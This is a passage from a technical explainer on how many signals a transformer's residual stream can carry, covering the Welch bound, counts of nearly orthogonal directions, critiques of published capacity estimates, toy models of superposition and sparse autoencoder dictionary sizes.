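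The sum does not preserve which 37 neurons were active. If a second neuron in a later layer has to respond to the accent detector alone, the other contributions along $u$ are errors in that neuron's input, and the accent detector needs its own direction. The write directions are the same as in the first case. Whether writers are adding to one signal or competing for one dimension depends on what later layers read, which $R$ does not measure.

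Models seem to add up signals in this way. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) studies prompts that name a person and continue "plays the sport of". Some heads attend to the person and write that person's attributes. Others attend to the relation and write many sports, and a third kind does both. The MLPs also raise the scores of many sports. The correct sport scores highest because it gets contributions from all of these sources. *InversionView* (2024) describes 25 heads in a factual-recall task that mostly moved the same thing, the subject's main attribute.

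Neither case is as clear-cut as the French example. The heads in *Summing Up the Facts* also raise the scores of many wrong answers, so they write in directions other than the shared one. *InversionView* found that different heads sometimes moved different attributes. In a real model, a hundred writers probably need more than one dimension but fewer than a hundred.

Szatkowski and colleagues found that the effective rank of neuron activations, an estimate of how many dimensions they vary along, fell relative to the number of neurons as models got larger. Larger models therefore seem to have more neurons that vary together, but this doesn't show that those neurons write along the same directions.

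### Signals that only the next layer needs

$R$ grows with depth because outputs are added to the count and never removed. But if only layer 4 reads a signal that layer 3 writes, layer 20 can overwrite it without losing anything useful. If every output stayed useful for $\tau$ layers, the number of useful outputs per dimension in the classic shape would level off at $5\tau$ instead of rising to $5L$. In a 50-layer model, that would be 50 rather than 250 for $\tau = 10$, and it would still be 5 for $\tau = 1$.

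Bandwidth is not freed automatically when a contribution is no longer used. The contribution can still interfere with later reads unless a component erases it or later writes grow large enough to make it negligible.

There is little direct evidence on how long signals stay useful. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) summarises the closest research, which is on removing layers. It cites Gromov and colleagues, who removed up to half the layers of a model with a small loss in performance, and Csordás and colleagues, who found that the second half of the layers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 contributed far less than the first half. These results suggest that later layers can do without many of the outputs. They don't establish how long a given output is needed, because removing a layer removes its output from every later layer at once.

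It is tempting to use the similarity between layers instead. The stream changes little from one layer to the next, which looks like proof that layers add little. Gahtan and colleagues show why it isn't. Suppose every layer adds an update of the same size and kind, entirely unrelated to all the others. The stream after layer 30 still contains everything it had after layer 20, and the standard similarity score between the two is $20/30$, or about 0.67. They combine such scores across all pairs of layers into an "effective depth", which equals $L$ if the states are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For unrelated updates it comes to

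$$\frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is below 2 for a model of any depth.

In 15 of the 16 real models they tested, effective depth was 20 to 44 percent below this value, mainly because updates from different layers were correlated. That is evidence of redundancy among writers rather than of short-lived signals. The evidence is fairly coarse, because the measurement averages the stream over all the tokens in a passage. The similarity score also ignores rotations, so two layers can score as highly similar and still write along different directions. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding that models leave their depth unused.

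### What the ratio leaves out

$R$ may also be too low, because it counts each neuron as one output. A neuron may respond to several unrelated properties of a text, and later layers may be able to tell these apart by which other neurons are active. Ten neurons that are either on or off have 1,024 joint patterns, so their ten outputs could distinguish far more than ten properties.

Attention heads also bring in signals from earlier tokens. A head of size 64 that attends to 1,000 of them draws on 1,000 stream vectors, each with many signals of its own. $R$ counts 64 dimensions for that head, however many tokens it attends to. That count is correct, but the head could bring in many more than 64 features.

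$R$ measures how many components can write to the stream relative to its width, not how many signals the stream carries. With a ratio of 125 halfway through a model, the stream could have plenty of spare room on most tokens, or it could carry more signals than it has dimensions.

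## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in the stream

If components write more than $d$ distinct signals to the stream, some of the directions that carry them must overlap. The harm depends on how large the overlaps are. In a wide stream, allowing even a small overlap makes room for an enormous number of extra directions.

Two unit vectors $u$ and $v$ are nearly orthogonal, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

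$$|u \cdot v| \le \varepsilon.$$

The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees, and a tolerance of 0.01 allows about half a degree on either side of a right angle. If one component writes an amount $b$ along $v$ and another reads along $u$, the error in what the second component reads is at most $\varepsilon|b|$.

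*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) distinguishes the dimension $d$, the number of directions $N$, and the number $k$ active at once. Allowing some overlap lets $N$ exceed $d$ but adds no dimensions. Near-orthogonality relates $N$ to $d$ and does not involve $k$.

### The smallest possible overlap

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the overlap among $N$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions when $N$ is larger than $d$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one form of the bound for the total squared overlap and another for the largest single overlap. The first form has a short proof.

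Make the vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$ the columns of a matrix $W$, and let $G = W^\top W$ be the $N \times N$ table of their dot products. Every diagonal entry of $G$ is 1, so the eigenvalues of $G$ add up to $N$. At most $d$ of them are nonzero, because $W$ has only $d$ rows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $d$ numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. Here that means $N/d$ each, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least $d(N/d)^2 = N^2/d$. The same sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of $G$, and the diagonal contributes $N$ of it. The rest is the overlap between different vectors:

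$$\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N^2}{d} - N \;=\; \frac{N(N-d)}{d}.$$

There are $N(N-1)$ terms on the left, and the largest is at least as big as the average. Dividing and taking the square root gives the second form:

$$\max_{i \ne j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}}.$$

When $N$ is much larger than $d$, the right-hand side is close to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so at least one pair of directions must overlap by about that much or more. The value of $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.036 at the width of GPT-2 small (768), 0.016 at a width of 4,096 and 0.009 at the width of GPT-3 (12,288).

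The first few extra directions require much less overlap. With $N = d + 1$ the bound is exactly $1/d$, or 0.0013 at a width of 768, and the corners of a regular simplex (the equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron in $d$ dimensions) achieve it. This agrees with Kainen and Kůrková's *Quasiorthogonal Dimension*, which reports that no extra direction fits when the tolerance is below about $1/d$. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* studies sets of $d + k$ vectors (here $k$ is the number of extra vectors) and finds the smallest possible overlap for $k = 1$, 2, 3, 7 and 23, but even this restricted problem is hard to solve exactly.

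Random directions keep the total squared overlap close to its minimum. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so the squared dot product of a random unit vector with any fixed one averages $1/d$. For $N$ random unit vectors, the expected total over ordered pairs is therefore $N(N-1)/d$, compared with a minimum of $N(N-d)/d$. At $N = 60d$ the two differ by less than 2 percent. Careful placement can reduce the largest single overlap much more than it reduces the total.

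### How many random directions stay within a tolerance

Suppose someone draws $N$ unit vectors at random and wants every pair to be nearly orthogonal. In a space of many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. A random $v$ is therefore likely to be almost perpendicular to any given $u$. Kainen and Kůrková use the standard bound

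$$P(u \cdot v \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Large negative overlaps are just as likely, so a pair breaks the tolerance with probability at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. The probability that at least one of them fails is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, a step known as a union bound:

$$P(\text{some pair fails}) \;\le\; \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\cdot 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2} \;<\; N^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

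The right-hand side is at most 1 when

$$N \;\le\; e^{d\varepsilon^2/4},$$

so a set of that size exists. With a tenth as many vectors, more than 99 percent of random draws succeed. Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues (2015), in *Approximation with Random Bases*, make the same point for vectors drawn from a high-dimensional cube: exponentially large sets of nearly orthogonal vectors are typical.

At a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 7 directions for a width of 768, 28,000 for a width of 4,096 and $2 \times 10^{13}$ for a width of 12,288. The first number is only a guarantee for vectors drawn at random, and it is far below the capacity of the space, which has 768 mutually perpendicular directions. The formula gives more than $d$ directions when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt{4\ln d/d}$, which is about 0.19 at a width of 768, 0.09 at 4,096 and 0.055 at 12,288.

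The guarantee is also strict, because a single bad pair disqualifies the whole set. Suppose instead that we draw $\tfrac12 e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$ vectors and remove one from each bad pair. On average, the number of bad pairs is less than half the number of vectors, so at least $\tfrac14 e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$ vectors can remain. At a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 200 million directions instead of 28,000. Kainen and Kůrková obtain the same exponent by packing caps onto a sphere.

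### Why published figures disagree

Popular accounts usually take their numbers from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about compressing data. Take any $N$ points in a space of any dimension and a distortion $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The lemma guarantees a linear map into $d$ dimensions that changes every squared distance between the points by a factor between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, provided that

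$$d \;>\; \frac{C \ln N}{\delta^2}$$

for some constant $C$. Applying the map to $N$ perpendicular unit vectors and the origin produces $N$ nearly orthogonal vectors in $d$ dimensions.

Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, shows why the lemma is a poor way to count directions at the width of a small language model. Published proofs give values of $C$ from 8 to 200. A distortion of $\delta$ in the squared distances can also produce an overlap of up to $2\delta/(1-\delta)$, so $\delta$ has to be about half the permitted overlap. With $C = 8$ and a permitted overlap of roughly a third, the lemma guarantees just 13 vectors at a width of 768. For a tolerance of 0.1, Luisto calculates that the width must reach about 30,000 before the lemma guarantees more vectors than dimensions. The guarantee is this weak because the lemma preserves the distances within any set of points,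 which is much more than near-orthogonality requires.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the argument used when the width is $d = 12{,}288$ and the tolerance is $\varepsilon = 0.1$. All four figures come from $N = e^{d\varepsilon^2/c}$ with different values of $c$, and the last two omit at most a small constant factor.

| Argument | $c$ | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| The lemma with $C = 8$ and $\delta = \varepsilon/2$ | 32 | 46 |
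| The lemma with $C = 8$ and $\delta = \varepsilon$ | 8 | 4.7 million |
| Random vectors with no bad pair | 4 | $2 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Packing, or random vectors after deletions | 2 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ |

The second row skips the conversion from distances to overlaps, which quadruples the exponent. Halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ to 0.05, as in the third row, has just as large an effect, reducing $2 \times 10^{13}$ to about 2,200. So a figure like the "billions" in *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions* means little without the tolerance and the constant behind it. When lawrenceyan shared that article on Hacker News, one commenter objected that it analysed spherical codes without mentioning any work on them.

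A spherical code is a set of points on a sphere whose pairwise dot products all stay below some limit. A set of nearly orthogonal directions is a spherical code in which each direction contributes two opposite points. Mathematicians don't know the exact maximum number of directions for widths like these, and simple upper limits are too loose to be useful. Luisto calculates how many caps would fit in the sphere's surface area, and gets at most $2.5 \times 10^{134}$ directions at a width of 768 and a tolerance of 0.1. The same method gives a limit of $10^{116}$ directions at a tolerance of zero, where the true maximum is 768.

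Kainen and Kůrková cite a result by Alon showing that the lemma's dependence on $N$ and $\delta$ is essentially the best possible. Better arrangements can still change the constant in the exponent, which matters a great deal at modest widths. Luisto started from random vectors and repeatedly nudged them apart. At a width of 768, this produced 5,000 directions with no overlap above 0.067, and 8,000 with none above 0.082. With 8,000 random vectors, the largest overlap would be about 0.2, while the Welch bound for that number is 0.034. GPT-2 small's stream therefore has room for at least 8,000 directions at a tolerance of 0.1, although the random formula guarantees only 7.

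### Do trained models pack better than chance?

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) tries to measure the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in trained models and calculate their capacity from it. For each model, Guha computes the cosine similarity of every pair of token embeddings, the fixed vectors that start the stream, and sets $\varepsilon$ to the mean plus two standard deviations. The idea is that similarities above this threshold mostly reflect real relationships, such as those between "cat", "Cat" and "cats", while those below it are incidental.

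The models fall into two classes. The first has $\varepsilon$ above 0.2 and an average similarity well above zero, and nearly all of its models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The second, which includes most of the wider models, has $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. Guha concludes that models in the first class do not pack their embeddings as nearly orthogonal directions, and applies the capacity calculation only to the second.

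Llama 2 7B belongs to the second class, with a width of 4,096 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0645. With $C = 8$, the lemma would allow about 8 directions at that tolerance. Guha also simulated random vectors, keeping the best of 1,000 draws each time, and found that $C \approx 3.03$ fitted the results. That value raises the number to 277, but the model has 32,000 token embeddings. Guha infers that training produces far better arrangements than chance.

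This inference doesn't hold, because it compares a threshold that many pairs exceed with a limit that applies to every pair. Luisto found that embedding similarities in several models are close to a bell-shaped distribution, in which about 2.3 percent of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. Llama 2 7B has about 512 million pairs of tokens, so if its similarities follow this distribution, roughly 12 million pairs overlap by more than 0.0645.

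Random vectors show the problem. Their similarities average zero and have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so Guha's method would give them an $\varepsilon$ of $2/\sqrt{d}$, regardless of how many there were. Then $d\varepsilon^2$ is always 4, and the formula fitted to random vectors allows only $e^{4/3.03} \approx 4$ directions. The method would therefore wrongly imply that a million random vectors are packed far better than random vectors can be.

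Applying Guha's measure to both trained embeddings and random vectors reverses the conclusion, because the trained embeddings are less orthogonal. At a width of 4,096, random vectors would have an $\varepsilon$ of 0.031, about half the value for Llama 2 7B. Every model in Guha's list has a higher $\varepsilon$ than random vectors of the same width would. The closest is Phi 2, with 0.055 against 0.040 for random vectors. The higher values are unsurprising, since Guha also finds that training shifts the similarities upwards and lengthens the tail of related tokens.

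Guha could reply that related tokens ought to overlap and shouldn't count as failures of packing. That seems right, but the top 2.3 percent of pairs may not be the related ones. The threshold excludes the same share of pairs among random vectors, none of which are related.

More generally, near-orthogonality is weak evidence of learned packing because it arises easily. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this criticism of two earlier papers on how models arrange concepts, arguing that the orthogonality they observed appears practically everywhere, including where it should not.

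A model can be in the class with high $\varepsilon$ and still have plenty of room in most of its dimensions. Luisto reports that GPT-2 small's embeddings have an average similarity of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.054, which would put the model in that class. A single component shared by every embedding could produce the high average. It would take up one dimension, and subtracting it would leave the other 767 free to distinguish the tokens.

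### A formula for well-placed directions

Guha's other experiment is more useful. Guha took random vectors in widths from 32 to 4,096 and ran an optimiser that penalised the largest overlaps. The sets contained from 2,000 to 32,000 vectors. Refitting only the constant $C$ in the usual formula gave an average error of about 975 percent. Replacing $\ln N$ with $\ln(N/d)$ reduced it to 7.9 percent:

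$$\varepsilon \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{C\ln(N/d)}{d}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N \;=\; d\,e^{d\varepsilon^2/C}, \qquad C \approx 1.29.$$

The change makes sense because the first $d$ directions can be perpendicular, so the overlap should be zero at $N = d$ and depend on how far $N$ exceeds $d$. Luisto's results support the finding that optimised vectors overlap much less than random ones, although Luisto's overlaps are somewhat larger than this formula predicts. Neither experiment shows that language models arrange their features this way.

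Guha uses a more flexible version of the formula, with four fitted constants, to calculate what the paper calls representational capacity. The estimates are between about $5 \times 10^5$ and $10^{11}$ directions for most models in the low-$\varepsilon$ class, and about 40 million for Llama 2 7B. These are long extrapolations from simulations with at most 32,000 vectors. The simpler formula fits those simulations almost as well, but it gives Llama 2 7B about 2.2 billion directions, 54 times as many.

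The capacities are also extremely sensitive to $\varepsilon$. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have a width of 8,192, but Guha's $\varepsilon$ is 0.0996 for Llama 2 and 0.0441 for Llama 3.1, which gives capacities of $8 \times 10^{15}$ and $4 \times 10^7$. The model with the less orthogonal embeddings gets the larger capacity because the formula takes the measured overlap to be the amount the model can tolerate. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable and that the link from embeddings to features elsewhere in the stream is only a hypothesis. Even the relative comparisons Guha recommends assume that $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, which the embeddings alone can't establish.

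### One direction for every writer

The formula for random vectors can also answer a question about the writer count. Suppose that every output dimension of every writer had its own random direction. There would then be $N = Rd$ directions, where $R$ is the oversubscription ratio after the last layer. Solving the formula for the tolerance gives

$$\varepsilon \;=\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{d}} \;=\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln (Rd)}{d}}.$$

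The table shows this calculation for five models. For the two mixture-of-experts models, $R$ includes every stored expert. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's stream has four vectors, and the calculation uses the width of one vector.

| Model | $d$ | $R$ | Directions | Typical overlap, $1/\sqrt{d}$ | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 60 | 46,080 | 0.036 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 144 | 590,000 | 0.016 | 0.11 |
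| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 480 | 5.9 million | 0.009 | 0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 4,659 | 13.4 million | 0.019 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 10,204 | 73 million | 0.012 | 0.10 |

The figures in the last column are slightly too high because the tail bound is loose. Using the exact distribution of the dot product lowers the figure for GPT-2 small to about 0.22, while those for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3 still round to 0.11 and 0.07. Better placement of the vectors could lower these figures much further. Guha's simple formula gives about 0.08 for GPT-2 small, although Guha did not test that many vectors at this width.

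GPT-2 small has the lowest oversubscription ratio in the table but the largest overlap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 170 times that ratio and less than half the overlap, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the number of writers but divides by the width itself. In GPT-3, doubling the number of writers would raise the largest overlap from 0.071 to 0.073, while doubling the width instead would lower it to 0.050. At GPT-3's width, it would take more than $10^{74}$ random directions to reach GPT-2 small's overlap.

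So wide models have enough nearly orthogonal directions, even on the implausible assumption that every output dimension needs its own. In a narrow model, the overlaps are noticeable. If one writer in GPT-2 small adds 10 units along its direction, the reader whose direction overlaps most with it could pick up an error of more than 2 units, though a typical reader would pick up only about 0.36.

These figures describe random directions, but trained write directions aren't random. Neurons that contribute to the same signal may have nearly parallel write directions, and a component that erases an earlier output has to write in the opposite direction. Large overlaps between trained write directions would therefore not show that the stream had run out of nearly orthogonal directions. The calculation shows only that such overlaps aren't geometrically necessary in a wide model.

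The ratio $R$ does have a direct geometric effect on the total overlap. Dividing the first form of the Welch bound by $N$ gives the average, over all directions, of the squared overlaps between one direction and all the others:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ne j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N-d}{d} \;=\; R-1.$$

This total is at least 59 for GPT-2 small and 479 for GPT-3, however well the directions are placed. A wider stream makes each overlap smaller, but at a fixed $R$ it also has proportionally more directions, so the total does not fall. The overlaps add up to a large error only if many directions are active on the same token.

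## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A wide stream has room for far more than $d$ nearly orthogonal directions, but a trained model doesn't have to use them. If it does, its features are in superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions from which later layers can still read them. Experiments on small artificial models show when training leads to superposition. For real language models, most of the evidence comes from large dictionaries of directions that researchers fit to the stream, and it is easy to infer too much from a dictionary's size.

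### Overlap and recovery

Shi and colleagues adopt a definition from Prieto and colleagues. It assumes that a vector $x$ is a sum of feature directions $w_i$, each multiplied by the feature's value $f_i$ on the current input:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,w_i$$

The features are in superposition if they meet two conditions:

1. Each direction overlaps at least one of the others, so their dot product is not zero.
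2. A single decoder, meaning a rule that calculates feature values from $x$, recovers every feature to within a chosen tolerance.

Recovery here means the fraction of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the feature's average scores 0.

The first condition excludes features that only look mixed. Suppose two features lie along the two axes of a plane, with one neuron for each axis. If we rotate both features by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both of them. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back separates the features. The stream has no built-in axes, so a coordinate that responds to several features is not evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found polysemantic neurons in networks wide enough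 to give every feature its own direction. Random starting weights had placed several features on the same neuron, and they stayed there during training.

The second condition excludes directions that no decoder can tell apart. For example, three features can be represented by unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If only one feature is active, with a positive value, a decoder can recover all three values exactly by taking the dot product of $x$ with each vector and setting negative results to zero. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and $x$ is zero, the same as when none are active. So whether these features are in superposition depends on how often they are active together.

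Two overlapping directions in a stream of width 768 could meet both conditions. To show that the stream holds more features than dimensions, researchers also have to show that the number of recoverable features exceeds $d$.

### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest example that Shi and colleagues work through, two features share a single number. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the shared number is

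$$x = f_1 - f_2.$$

The decoder estimates the first feature as $x$ when $x$ is positive and the second as $-x$ when $x$ is negative. Each estimate is 0 otherwise. Both estimates are correct when at most one feature is active. When both are active, $x$ is 0, so both estimates are 0 and each has a squared error of 1. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected total squared error is $2p^2$.

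The alternative is to store only the first feature and always read the second as 0. The error is then 1 whenever the second feature is active, or $p$ on average. Sharing has the lower error when

$$2p^2 < p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < \tfrac12.$$

If each feature is active 1 percent of the time, sharing a dimension gives an error of 0.0002, while dropping a feature gives an error of 0.01, 50 times as large.

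The threshold of one half depends on the decoders. Guessing the dropped feature's average, $p$, reduces the error to $p(1-p)$. Sharing, with its decoder unchanged, then has the lower error only when $p$ is below one third. For rare features, the choice of decoder hardly matters.

The nonlinear step matters much more. Since $f_1$ and $f_2$ contribute equally to the variance of $x$, the best linear decoder accounts for only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. The decoder that treats positive and negative values separately approaches perfect recovery as $p$ shrinks. A neuron can treat them separately because it applies a nonlinear function to its input.

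### What trained toy models do

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on a larger version of this problem. The network receives $N$ feature values. Each is 0 with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses these values into $d$ numbers. The transpose of $W$, a bias $b$ and a ReLU then turn the $d$ numbers back into $N$ values:

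$$x = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b).$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error in feature $i$ counts.

When the network had two dimensions for five features of different importance, the number it stored depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, as in the example above, and dropped the least important one. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

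In another experiment, 20 features had to fit in five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A network without the ReLU learned only the five most important features. With the ReLU, features began to share dimensions as sparsity rose, starting with the less important ones and eventually including all of them. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

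The loss of the network without the ReLU shows why it never shares. Up to details, it has two parts:

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|w_i\|^2\right)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first part falls when the network represents another feature, and the second rises when that feature's direction overlaps the others. Without the ReLU, a feature beyond the $d$th never lowers the first part enough to offset the rise in the second. The ReLU removes negative errors on inactive features, so two features in opposite directions add no error when only one is active. A negative bias can also remove small positive errors, but it shrinks the readings of active features.

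To see how sharp the change is, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The second feature could be dropped, share the dimension or take it over. The networks switched abruptly between these outcomes, close to where a calculation comparing the losses of the three arrangements predicted.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also tested features that tend to be active together. With two groups of ten such features in ten dimensions, the network learned almost perpendicular directions within each group, while directions from different groups overlapped. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. If language models do the same, features active on the same token would overlap less than randomly chosen ones.

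Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. They built their data with sparse features that outnumbered the dimensions, and their loss penalised errors in every feature. A language model only has to predict the next token, so it may have no reason to keep a feature that a researcher can name.

### How features divide up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it receives:

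$$C_i \;=\; \frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator includes $j=i$, so $C_i$ is at most 1. It equals 1 when $w_i$ is perpendicular to every other direction. If two features of equal length point in opposite directions and are perpendicular to all the others, each has a capacity of one half. A feature with no direction has a capacity of 0.

The capacities add up to at most $d$. To see why, take $W$ and the table of dot products $G = W^\top W$ as in the proof of the Welch bound, and let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the rows of $W$. Write $e_i$ for the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Since $PG = G$, the dot product of $Pe_i$ with $Ge_i$ is $G_{ii}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

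$$G_{ii}^2 \;\le\; P_{ii}\sum_{j}G_{ij}^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C_i \le P_{ii} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i \;\le\; \operatorname{rank}(W) \;\le\; d.$$

The toy model with five features reached this limit at every stage. Its total capacity was 2 whether it represented two features with a dimension each, four with half a dimension each, or five with two fifths each, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition raises the number of features without raising the total capacity. If every output dimension of every writer in GPT-2 small had its own direction, the average capacity would be at most 1/60. That wouldn't make the features unreadable, because capacity doesn't measure how often overlapping features are active.

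Training should give a feature more capacity as long as doing so lowers the loss by more than giving it to another feature would. In a simplified model with quadratic neurons, Scherlis and colleagues solve this problem exactly. Features above some importance $\lambda$ get a full dimension, and the least important get nothing. Those in between share, but only if the kurtosis $\kappa$ of the feature values, which measures how much they are dominated by rare large values, is above 3. The features that share are those with importance between

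$$\frac{2\lambda}{\kappa-1} \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda.$$

A feature that is nonzero with probability $p$, and is then equally likely to take a large positive or negative value, has a kurtosis of $1/p$. If it is active 1 percent of the time, the upper end of this range is about 50 times the lower end. If it is active more than a third of the time, there is no sharing. These thresholds apply to one loss function and to independent features, but in the other toy models too, sharing suits rare features of middling importance.

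### Carrying features and computing them

The networks of Elhage and colleagues compress a list of values and recover it. Those of Scherlis and colleagues imitate a calculation using fewer neurons than it would otherwise take. The first task is closer to what the residual stream does, because the stream does no processing of its own. The second is closer to what an MLP layer does.

A network needs much more width to compute a large number of features than to store them. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute many yes-or-no features, each from a few inputs. The number of dimensions needed to store the results grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But for a network of fixed depth to be able to compute every set of results in the families Adler and Shavit studied, its width must grow at least roughly as the square root of the number of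 features. A model could therefore run short of neurons to compute new features long before it ran short of directions to store them.

A polysemantic neuron is not enough to show superposition in the residual stream, because it may be reading two unrelated features with perpendicular directions in the stream rather than computing with overlapping features. Researchers have to look for superposition in the stream's own activations.

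### Dictionaries larger than the stream

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Its encoder turns a stream vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder has one direction for each latent and rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its latent's value. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the vector accurately using few active latents. If the stream is a sparse sum of many overlapping directions, an SAE with more latents than the stream has dimensions might find them.

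*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the stream. Some latents had clear meanings, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. Anthropic did not publish the model's width. If it were 16,384, the largest in the table of models above, the biggest SAE would have about 2,000 latents per dimension.

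Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Their method keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the number of active latents directly.

More recent dictionaries are often smaller, because researchers mostly train them on small open models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses dictionaries from the public Gemma Scope collection, with 16,384 latents for each layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries of 73,728 latents for the same model and larger ones for Llama-3-8B. *Less is Enough* (2026) tries several sizes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

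| Model and source | Width | Latents | Latents per dimension | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues | not published | 1.0 to 33.6 million | unknown | under 300 |
| Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | 2,304 | 16,384 | 7 | about 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues | 2,304 | 73,728 | 32 | 80 to 320 |
| Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues | 4,096 | 131,072 | 32 | 80 to 320 |
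| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Less is Enough* | 4,096 | 16,384 to 131,072 | 4 to 32 | 10 to 40 |

All these dictionaries have more latents than the stream has dimensions, but researchers chose their sizes. The table's two Gemma-2-2B rows describe the same stream, yet one dictionary is 4.5 times as large as the other. *Less is Enough* varies dictionary size eightfold and finds that this doesn't much affect its application, generating varied training data. Researchers also largely choose how many latents are active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection whose SAEs come in versions with small, medium and large targets for the number of active latents.

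### Latents that are not separate features

Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of latents were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left about 12 million live latents in the largest. Later work suggests that the dead latents resulted from the training method rather than from a shortage of features in the stream. Gao and colleagues had up to 90 percent dead latents without special measures, but only 7 percent in their GPT-4 dictionary after they changed the starting weights and added a term to the loss.

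Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found a geometric reason for many dead latents. They were most common where activations varied mainly within a smaller subspace, because many randomly chosen starting directions pointed mostly outside it. In a dictionary of a million latents for the attention layer's output, rather than the whole stream, starting inside the subspace and using a different training algorithm cut the dead share from 87 percent to below 1 percent. The share of dead latents is therefore a poor guide to the number of features, since better training can lower it without the model having gained a feature.

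Several live latents can also divide up a single feature, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one latent for dogs where a larger one has separate latents for several breeds. Gemma Scope 2 trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, and according to *Beyond a Bag of Features*, the smaller ones tend to capture broad, widely reused latents and the larger ones more specific concepts. All of these dictionaries describe the same stream, so some of the extra latents in the larger ones may only describe the same features in finer detail.

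Splitting can't explain all the growth, though. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally must be to have a latent for it. We would expect this if larger dictionaries also picked up rarer features that smaller ones missed.

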